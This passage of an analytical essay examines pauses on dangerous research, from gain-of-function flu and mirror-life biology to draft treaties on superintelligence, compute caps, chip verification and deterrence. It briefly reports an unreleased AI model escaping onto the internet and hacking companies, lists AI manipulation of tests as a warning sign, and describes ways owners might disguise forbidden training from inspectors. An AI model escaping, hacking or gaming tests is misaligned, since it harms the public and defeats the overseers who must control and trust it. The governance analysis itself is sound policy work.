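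In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether such a virus might arise naturally, so that governments could prepare. The original flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Critics thought a laboratory accident, or someone copying the method, could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

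In January 2012, thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They extended it, and it lasted a year. Several governments used the time to write or review safety rules, and both teams published their methods in full. The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, saying that work could resume wherever governments had settled their rules. This was a weakness, because the people who decided that the questions were answered were waiting to resume their own work.

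The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The government stopped funding experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten. It did not cover research funded by others.

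The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits that ran to more than a thousand pages, but experts still disagreed widely about the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a colleague estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his research would start one less than once in 33 billion years. When officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years, they had a new procedure for reviewing each proposal but had not resolved the disagreement.

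That procedure did not last either. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a germ or toxin more dangerous and do serious harm to society. Officials issued the replacement policy more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

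The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) permanently denies federal funds to research likely to have any of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist a vaccine. A single review board must check borderline proposals. Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose their federal grants for up to five years. Under the policy, nobody should do the forbidden work "in any circumstance", which is closer to relinquishment than to delay, though officials must review the policy at least every four years.

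The policy has limited reach over privately funded research. Universities that take federal grants must report dangerous research that has other funding, but the policy only encourages laboratories without such grants to follow similar rules. A wider ban would need a new law, as the policy states.

The policy's critics include people who want strict rules. Lipsitch told a Chinese magazine, in an article carried by Huxiu as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), that it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should spend money on safer laboratories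 and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The suspended researchers also didn't know when they would get an answer. An NIH notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept their work on hold until the agency had rules for applying the policy. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue these rules, and another gives them 180. A tuberculosis researcher in 2026 had to wait for guidance even after receiving twelve pages of policy, whereas a scientist in 1974 could tell from a short letter whether an experiment was covered.

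### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it. If a mirror bacterium could find enough food, it might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

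In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making a mirror organism unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support attempts. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and they believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

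Others had seen the danger much earlier. A 1992 letter in a journal urged anyone planning to synthesise life to think about mirror organisms before starting. James Smith, who directs the fund set up to carry on the discussion, showed the letter in *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), his slides for a workshop at the US National Academies. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror life projects after the letter, some as recently as 2019. The warning evidently had little effect until researchers in the field took it up and funders listened.

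The scientists who issued the 2024 warning did not ask anyone to give up mirror molecules. Drugs made from them could last longer because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. According to a United Nations University (UNU) summary of their brief, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers consider these molecules a low risk and mirror life a possible catastrophe. It is harder to decide which steps between a molecule and a living cell researchers should avoid. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a dispute in *Nature* that September, in which Ting Zhu, a biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, discussed whether to stop research on the molecules too. The National Academies workshop that month was partly about which technical milestones to govern.

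Some scientists also doubt the size of the danger. A Dr Perrin told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the report behind the warning should have said more about how the immune system might respond and how many drugs might work. Ruslan Medzhitov, who co-wrote the report, replied in effect that the stakes were worldwide, so "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed." Researchers can safely test many of the disputed points by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making an organism that could grow.

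Institutions have since been quick to issue statements. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, a newsletter from biosecurity groups, reports that the World Health Organization published an explainer on the risks and that the British government promised to work on them. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly declared that "such organisms should never be created". The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four chairs include the head of a Chinese research institute, is drafting recommendations on where governments should draw the lines. In the firmest measure so far, a footnote in the July 2026 American policy extends the funding ban to creating mirror organisms. According to Huxiu, no government had outlawed the research by September 2026.

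The supporters of restraint have a clear aim, and the main funders can do a lot to enforce it for now, but nobody has the authority to overrule a country or a billionaire who disagrees. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, Kalra and colleagues (2026) estimate that scientists might be able to make mirror life in ten to thirty years. This is the early stage that Collingridge described, when people can still easily change course, and in this case they also have a fairly specific idea of what to avoid. However, the pause is untested because nobody is able to make mirror life yet.

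### Looking for more cases

Five pauses in biology are a small sample, and two groups of researchers have looked for more examples. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes some of them. Maas later wrote that his list had reached about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more study, and he invited comments on it.

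His strongest examples are weapons. Countries undertook or considered 31 to 38 programmes to build nuclear weapons, and most ended without a bomb. The American, British and Soviet governments abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

Other examples on the list are evidence that people don't always build useful machines as soon as they can, but not that people can decide to wait and then keep to the decision. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for a long time because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine,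 though the poor range of early batteries probably contributed a lot.

Maas thinks that lists like his miss many cases because a weapon that nobody built gets less attention than a failed arms treaty, and later readers assume the weapon would never have worked. He is probably right, but it is hard to know how much to correct for this, because many of the forgotten ideas may really have been bad ones.

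AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, used a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looked for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to study. This method can show that people sometimes resist a large temptation, but not how often, because nobody counted the times they gave in.

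Jeffrey Heninger's three case studies for the project covered geoengineering, nuclear power and "challenge trials", in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that rejecting nuclear power cost $1 billion to $10 billion and led to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, since the alternative was often coal. It estimates that not running challenge trials during the COVID-19 pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. This second estimate assumes that the trials would have brought vaccines forward by a month or more, which is uncertain because factories also needed time to make the doses.

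Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws several lessons from these cases. Regulators tend to refuse approval because they take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Technologies that people seldom use also improve slowly. Nuclear plants became cheaper with experience until about 1970, then more expensive as regulation and opposition grew. Small groups of scientists can also have great influence early on. After one eminent climate scientist wrote in 2006 about cooling the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. This also suggests that a taboo can end quickly when it depends on a few people's opinions.

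Korzekwa's main doubt is about how much of the money the companies would have received. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone who breathes it, but an electricity company can't bill them for it. A vaccine maker would not have earned most of the trillions that an earlier vaccine might have saved. The companies therefore resisted a much smaller temptation than the totals suggest.

### When restraint has held

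The biological cases partly fit the sceptical view that pauses hold only when the gains are small, the researchers know one another and the equipment is rare.

| Pause | Reward for going ahead | Who was able to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientific fame, and soon money | A small but growing field | Held in open science |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | Small | Probably a few expert teams | No proven breach |
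| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Fame, perhaps later a market | Many laboratories, with a clinic's help | One known breach, three children |
| Dangerous flu research, 2012–13 | Papers and grants | A few secure laboratories | Held for a year |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Uncertain | Nobody yet | Untested |

The pause in recombinant DNA research is the best evidence that scientists will postpone work even when they could gain a lot from it. Leading researchers stopped, although the technique soon earned Berg a Nobel Prize and later produced a huge industry. However, they were giving up only months, and they lost little ground to rivals because their rivals had stopped too. Of the games described earlier, this was a stag hunt with an added penalty for breaking the agreement, since anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach and angered the people who reviewed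 their papers and grants.

The sceptic has a stronger argument that the scientists' restraint depended on their knowing one another. In the summer of 1971 Berg lectured on his plans at a course in Sicily, and afterwards about eighty people sat up until midnight drinking beer and arguing about the hazards, as he recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Scientists in a field that small can keep track of one another's work. CRISPR spread through thousands of laboratories within a few years, and even then some of He Jiankui's acquaintances knew what he was planning, but they had no agreed place to report him.

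Control over something that people need seems to matter more than rare equipment. Laboratories in 1974 needed grants and Cohen's DNA ring more than expensive machines. The American government could stop 21 virus projects in 2014 because it funded them. This control weakens when private investors fund the research, as they did with insulin and are now doing with heritable editing.

Restraint on nuclear power and challenge trials also held despite strong incentives to proceed, at least for society as a whole. Italy gave up valuable electricity when it stopped producing nuclear power after a 1987 referendum. But it could buy power from France, and closing its reactors didn't expose it to military attack. The scientific pauses faced no military competition either, except from the Soviet programme, which ignored them. Most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes did face military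 rivals, and they are the best evidence that restraint can survive such pressure. Many of them, however, had an ally's protection or feared an ally's anger.

According to Maas, it has been easier for a country or company to hold back alone when the technology needed many steps before it paid off, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI. Mirror life only partly meets the first condition, because mirror-image drugs could be profitable long before anyone could build a mirror bacterium, and the companies making the drugs would develop some of the tools needed to build one.

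A pause also has to be more reliable when one breach can do more damage. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm. The same was true of heritable editing, where He's breach affected three children. With a mirror bacterium, one breach might be enough to cause the harm the pause is meant to prevent. If five laboratories could make one and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so over a decade, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one would. With two hundred equally careful laboratories, the chance is about 87 percent.

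## How a worldwide delay could be agreed, checked and ended

In 1974 a short letter was enough to make biologists postpone some experiments for seven months. A delay that has to bind rival governments for years needs a much longer document, which must specify what triggers the delay, which activity it covers, who decides and by what vote, how the parties check on one another, what happens to violators, and what ends the delay.

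The most detailed proposals concern AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. The treaty would stop work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

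### What sets it off

Scher and colleagues would start the delay as soon as governments agree, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Starting early also makes checking easier. Until a dangerous system exists, inspectors only have to look for training, the long computation that produces a new system, but after that they also have to watch what people do with the dangerous system.

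In August 2025 the MIRI team judged that running existing AI systems could not bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is now out of date. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that Anthropic's models are clearly better than people at speeding up the training of an AI model when both have the same amount of time. A delay that began today would probably have to cover some uses of existing systems too.

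Governments could instead sign a conditional treaty, which would take effect only when agreed warning signs appeared. Wagman (2026), who has headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes this in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. The signs she lists include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If danger was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause particular kinds of work.

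A conditional treaty should be easier to sign, because a government that thinks the danger is remote will expect the conditions never to be met. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds would let people with different forecasts compromise in this way. One example it gives of a threshold is an AI system finding a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption.

It is difficult to set the threshold early enough. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate, a threshold set at half the dangerous level would give five months' warning, and one set at an eighth would give fifteen. The MIRI draft allows 120 days just for countries to find and register their chips. With five months' warning, that would leave about a month for everything else, including the argument over whether the threshold had been reached. A conditional treaty therefore needs its inspectors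 and registers in place long before then.

Companies may also see the signs before anyone else and keep quiet. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its unreleased models had got onto the internet and hacked other companies. IFP wants Congress to require such disclosures and to protect employees who speak up.

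### Why the proposals limit computing power

Ideally a treaty would forbid dangerous abilities, but nobody can tell exactly what a system will be able to do before training it. The drafts therefore limit computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition.

Computing power is convenient to limit because it depends on physical objects. People can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border in seconds, but training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of those chips. China has a smaller supply chain of its own. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, compares large amounts of computing power to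 enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make.

The MIRI draft forbids any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a registered building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This requirement slows anyone trying to break the other rule with a small unregistered cluster, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors who found a large unregistered cluster would not have to work out what its owner intended, as with uranium mines under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

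Aguirre proposes a starting cap of 10^27 operations for training, a thousand times the MIRI limit and more than any system had used when he wrote. He would also cap running speed at 10^20 operations per second, very roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips. He relies on liability to discourage dangerous systems that fit under these caps. Developers of AI that was at once highly capable, general and able to act alone would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they were not careless, and their executives could be personally liable. They could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control.

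His version would block fewer useful systems, but it works only if superintelligence needs more than 10^27 operations, and nobody knows whether it does. Liability is also a poor deterrent against a disaster so severe that no courts would be left to enforce it.

### How a fixed limit wears away

Better methods let developers get the same results from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. IFP thinks it may now be falling to a tenth or less each year. The table shows how much computation at the original efficiency would be needed to match a run of 10^24 operations done in later years.

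| Years after the limit begins | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 10^29 |

At the faster rate, the strict MIRI limit would allow after three years what Aguirre's cap allows on its first day.

Chips also get cheaper. Aguirre cites a finding that the same performance has cost about 30 percent less each year. If that continued, the computing power of 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035. Inspectors who began by visiting a few hundred data centres would eventually need to check computers owned by small businesses and hobbyists.

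Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch more and more people. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general AI systems, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they can't see how a limit on computation would last without it. They fear sudden jumps more than steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

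Aguirre accepts that caps on computing power will become harder to maintain, but argues that the delay they provide is still valuable. This seems the more realistic expectation. Such caps can support a delay of several years, but a delay of several decades would depend on the research ban, which is much harder to check.

### Who decides

The talks on autonomous weapons require the consent of every member country, but the MIRI draft gives decisions to an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. Both must agree before the Council acts, and either can veto the rulings of the technical body below it. In an emergency, the director of that body can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

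Scher and colleagues chose the United States and China because nobody else could make the delay work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Other countries would have a reason to join, since members could not sell AI chips to outsiders without special permission. But they would have little say afterwards, because the Council could amend the treaty without their votes.

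Requiring both China and the United States to agree also weakens inspections. Any member could ask for a surprise visit to a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it, so either country could block a visit to a site in its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it.

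Aguirre proposes that countries start by putting the same limits into their own laws, without a powerful world body. The chips would help to enforce those limits. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new electronic licence, and the licence could require signatures from several governments. Each government would then have less reason to fear that another was secretly ignoring the rules, provided nobody found a way around the licence check.

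### What inspectors can check

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Sales records would help, as would whistleblowers, to whom their treaty offers asylum. Counting the chips inside a country is not enough, because its companies can rent chips abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

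Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to learn what the chips are doing without stealing the owner's secrets. Several methods exist in early form:

- Electricity meters can often distinguish training, which tends to draw more power in large coordinated peaks, from the everyday running of a finished model. Nobody knows how well this works against an owner who deliberately disguises the pattern.
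- Slow cables between chips can make large-scale training impractical while still letting the chips answer customers' questions, at least with the methods of 2025.
- Chips can report their own location and some facts about the code they run. If a chip returns a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light.
- A trusted AI system could read the owner's confidential records, tell the inspectors only whether a breach had occurred, and then lose its memory of them. The owner might find a way to trick it.

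Inspectors could also re-run a sample of a data centre's computing jobs, much as tax officials audit a sample of returns. Suppose the data centre keeps a sealed record of everything its chips do, and inspectors repeat a random 1 percent of the jobs. An owner who disguises ten forbidden jobs has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, but one who disguises 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. A big training run consists of many steps, so even light auditing should expose it. These figures assume that the record is complete and that repeating a disguised job always reveals it.

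None of these methods was ready for a treaty in 2026. IFP found that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them, even on an optimistic count. Amodo, an engineering firm, describes some of the work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It is building a trial system that re-runs computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Both companies would gain from a treaty that required such tools. Scher and colleagues expect controls built into chips to need two to five more years before they can resist a capable government. Until then, they propose stationing inspectors in data centres and requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot establish.

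Some rules may be impossible to check. IFP gives the example of a rule that allows a certain kind of training only if its purpose is to make AI safer. This is awkward for anyone who, like Gan, wants to use a delay for safety research, because from outside that research might look just like an attempt to build a more capable system.

Research that needs little computing is even harder to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Their proposed treaty would allow American and Chinese officials to interview these people, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could still pursue a new approach unnoticed.

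### Preparing the option

IFP wants the United States to prepare for a possible slowdown in AI, though it does not recommend one now, partly because poor tools lead to crude agreements. Without better tools, IFP warns, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". If inspectors can tell only whether a data centre is switched on, they can enforce only an agreement to switch it off. With better tools, governments could forbid only the most dangerous work.

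IFP therefore proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to develop the tools and build a data centre that outsiders can fully check. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team has cheated. American intelligence agencies would search for undeclared data centres abroad.

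The same report recommends tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. IFP believes that these and other measures might extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, which would give Washington more time and more bargaining power. But the controls could also make a freeze harder to negotiate. China already sees them as an attempt to hold it back, and a country that is far behind has less to gain from a freeze and more reason to build chips that nobody else can track.

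The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) concentrates on diplomacy. Written before talks planned for that September, it proposes a hotline for urgent AI dangers, a regular working group, a promise by both countries to publish their research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It also proposes that the two countries define a "genuine security threat", a phrase from Chinese state television, which called for separating such threats from ordinary competition. That definition could be the most useful of the five steps, because a conditional treaty would need it as its trigger.

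### What happens to a violator

Under the MIRI draft, a country that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, the loss of its AI chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a breach could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to publicly explain its choice of target and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Governments might abuse this power, which is a serious objection to the whole scheme.

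Leaving the treaty would not end these obligations. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that year. Scher and colleagues proposed this rule with North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind. It might work against a small country, but the United States or China could keep its chips and, as a Council member, veto any finding that it had broken the treaty. Other countries could then only threaten to attack, and a nuclear power might well retaliate even if it had promised not to.

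In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one great power tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that this prospect could discourage everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing incentives governments already have and ways to make this deterrence stable, not calling for attacks.

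Deterrence does not need a treaty, a council or foreign inspectors, but it does need good spies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. Countries have sabotaged weapons programmes before, as when the Allies attacked Nazi Germany's nuclear work, but the targets were enemies or weaker states.

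*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that it could become less reliable over time. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop a project, and each side would have to guess whether the other would launch them. Better algorithms would weaken deterrence, as they would a treaty, because they would let a project fit into a small building, making it hard to find and easy to move. Each government would also draw its own line between ordinary progress and a bid for superintelligence, and might not learn where the other's line was until it had crossed it.

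### Whether the parties need to trust each other

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, rejected a pause in September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Pessimists can also point to the Soviet germ weapons programme, which went unproven for years despite its size.

The Center for American Progress replies that governments need only understand the danger to themselves, and argues that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear an AI that causes nationwide chaos. Wagman agrees that neither side will trust the other and that perfect checking is impossible. She wants to make discovery likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is more sensible than cheating. If each side wants to stop as long as the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt, the two sides may need only inspections to make an agreement work.

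Wagman's reasoning works for most treaties, where other countries can still punish a cheat after catching it. A country that secretly finished a controllable superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. Inspectors would therefore have to discover the cheating early enough for other governments to act before the work was complete. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty may leave little time for this, because it lets countries keep their chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the AI services they already use.

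The optimists about checking a delay have the stronger case as long as dangerous AI requires enormous data centres, which are hard to conceal. The pessimists are right that small groups looking for more efficient methods would be hard to detect. If those groups succeed, data centres will matter less, and the pessimists will be right about checking a delay in general.

### What ends it

The MIRI treaty has no end date. Its members would hold a review every three years, and Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions: a record of solving AI alignment problems over several years, wide agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under international monitoring. They add that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Each condition is reasonable, but together they could prolong the delay for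 a very long time. If all six were required, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting them all by then would be only about 26 percent.

Without a clear rule for ending it, a delay can easily become permanent. Officials would fear being blamed for lifting it, like the cautious regulators Korzekwa describes. Companies that sell the permitted systems may also like having no new competition.

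The delay could also collapse. A government that expected to wait five years and sees no end after eight has a growing reason to leave, especially if it suspects that others are about to. Checking also becomes harder each year as development methods improve. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may eventually have to compare the risk that a secret project succeeds with the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Once one leader seems close to abandoning the treaty, the others have to consider doing the same.

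A fixed end date avoids some of this but creates other problems. Countries keep an agreement partly because cheating would lose them their rivals' future cooperation. That deterrent disappears in the last year, and a country that expects its rivals to cheat then has less reason to comply the year before. Developers would also stockpile chips for the day the ban ended. The MIRI draft would let the Council limit chip production, partly to prevent this.

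The default matters as much as the date, because it determines which government gets its way if the two disagree. The more impatient government can end a delay that lapses unless both renew it, while the more cautious one can prolong a delay that continues unless both lift it. A larger group of countries could vote instead, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were entitled to do in 1995, though the great powers might not accept the result.

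Governments could also end the delay in steps. They might raise the training limit tenfold, test the resulting systems, and raise it again only if the tests go well, while keeping the inspectors in place. The restrictions would then not end for everyone at once, and the delay would gradually become a limit on the pace of development. But each step would depend on a test that shows whether a more capable system is safe, and until researchers have one, governments would have to guess when they vote.

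## The dangers of a power to stop technology, and the alternatives

MIRI's draft AI treaty would let one country bomb another's data centre. That is a great deal of power for a treaty that covers only one industry. Dealing with every dangerous technology, wherever it appeared, would require much more. Some people who accept all four premises of the argument would rather accept the risks of the technology than create that much power.

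### What general protection would take

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world in which someone may invent a black ball. People could stop developing technology, change human motives, police individuals closely enough to prevent mass killings, or give some body real authority over states. He thinks that a complete halt to technological development is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing motives would hardly help against a weapon that one person could use, because the change would have to reach everyone. The remaining options are policing and global governance.

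Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. In today's population that is over 8,000 people, and the police would have to stop them while they were still preparing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

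Even a very accurate system would make a lot of mistakes. Suppose there were 8,200 would-be attackers and the software recognised all of them, but also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 820,000 innocent people worldwide, or a hundred for every attacker. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support jailing people at that ratio once nuclear explosions had ruined a few great cities. If a single attacker could kill billions, the police would have to stop practically all of them. If all 8,200 tried and the police had a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 56 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

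Every country would have to take part. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even on the grounds that its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. A world authority could compel such a state to join. It could also order all governments to dismantle their nuclear weapons, and perhaps keep some itself in case anyone rebuilt theirs. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the authority would not have to be legitimate. A single superpower would be enough if it could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency.

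Bostrom argues that research could safely continue under the policing he describes, because nobody would be able to use the results destructively. Such policing is therefore not quite a power to delay technology. It would suppress acts that almost everyone opposes, such as blowing up a city. Research usually has supporters, including customers, patients and admirers, so a body that could stop it would need a broader power, which would be easier to abuse.

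Bostrom doesn't say whether the world should build any of this. The drawbacks he lists include despots who become safe from rebellion, people who grow too cautious to say anything unusual, and a world government permanently captured by a bad ideology. The benefits might include less crime, fewer wars and more help for the poor. He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour, which gets stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom looked for new advantages of governance but treated its disadvantages as already familiar. He wants people to look just as hard for new disadvantages.

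Bostrom argues against waiting for proof of danger, because a blogger might explain how to misuse a newly published laboratory result within days, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that it would be a risk even if nobody intended to switch the system fully on.

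### A tyranny with nobody outside it

Cruel governments have often ended because foreigners defeated them. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945, and a Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, after about a fifth of Cambodia's people had died under its rule. A worldwide tyranny would face no foreign armies. The Soviet Union did collapse from within, but many of its citizens knew that people in other countries lived better, and people under a worldwide tyranny would have no other countries to compare with their own.

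Critics who want research to stay free add that the authority could become dangerous even under sincere leaders. It would have to stay in power to go on protecting humanity, which would give those leaders a reason to crush dissent. Ambitious groups everywhere would also want to control it, whether or not they cared about safety.

To help the system resist capture, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use it, and showing each official only the information they need. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in panic after an attack. These safeguards would help, but an authority strong enough to overrule every government might also be strong enough to remove them.

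The other reply is that extinction is worse than tyranny. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted surveillance and oppression, whereas an AI that permanently took control would plausibly kill everyone. Whether this justifies a world authority depends on the probabilities and on how bad tyranny would be. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, and a world authority would cut that to 2 percent. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the authority is worth having only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below about 8 percent. If tyranny is half as bad, the limit is about 16 percent.

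Nobody can measure these chances, but the cumulative risk of capture grows with time. If the risk were half a percent a year, it would reach about 5 percent over a decade and 39 percent over a century. A temporary authority is therefore much easier to defend than a permanent one, but black balls of the "easy nukes" kind might require a permanent one.

### Good inventions blocked, bad ones built

An authority might also use its power to stop harmless technologies. New industries make new people rich, and those people want political influence, so rulers who mainly want to stay in control have a reason to prefer stagnation. With no rival country to compare themselves to, their subjects might never learn how much better off they could have been.

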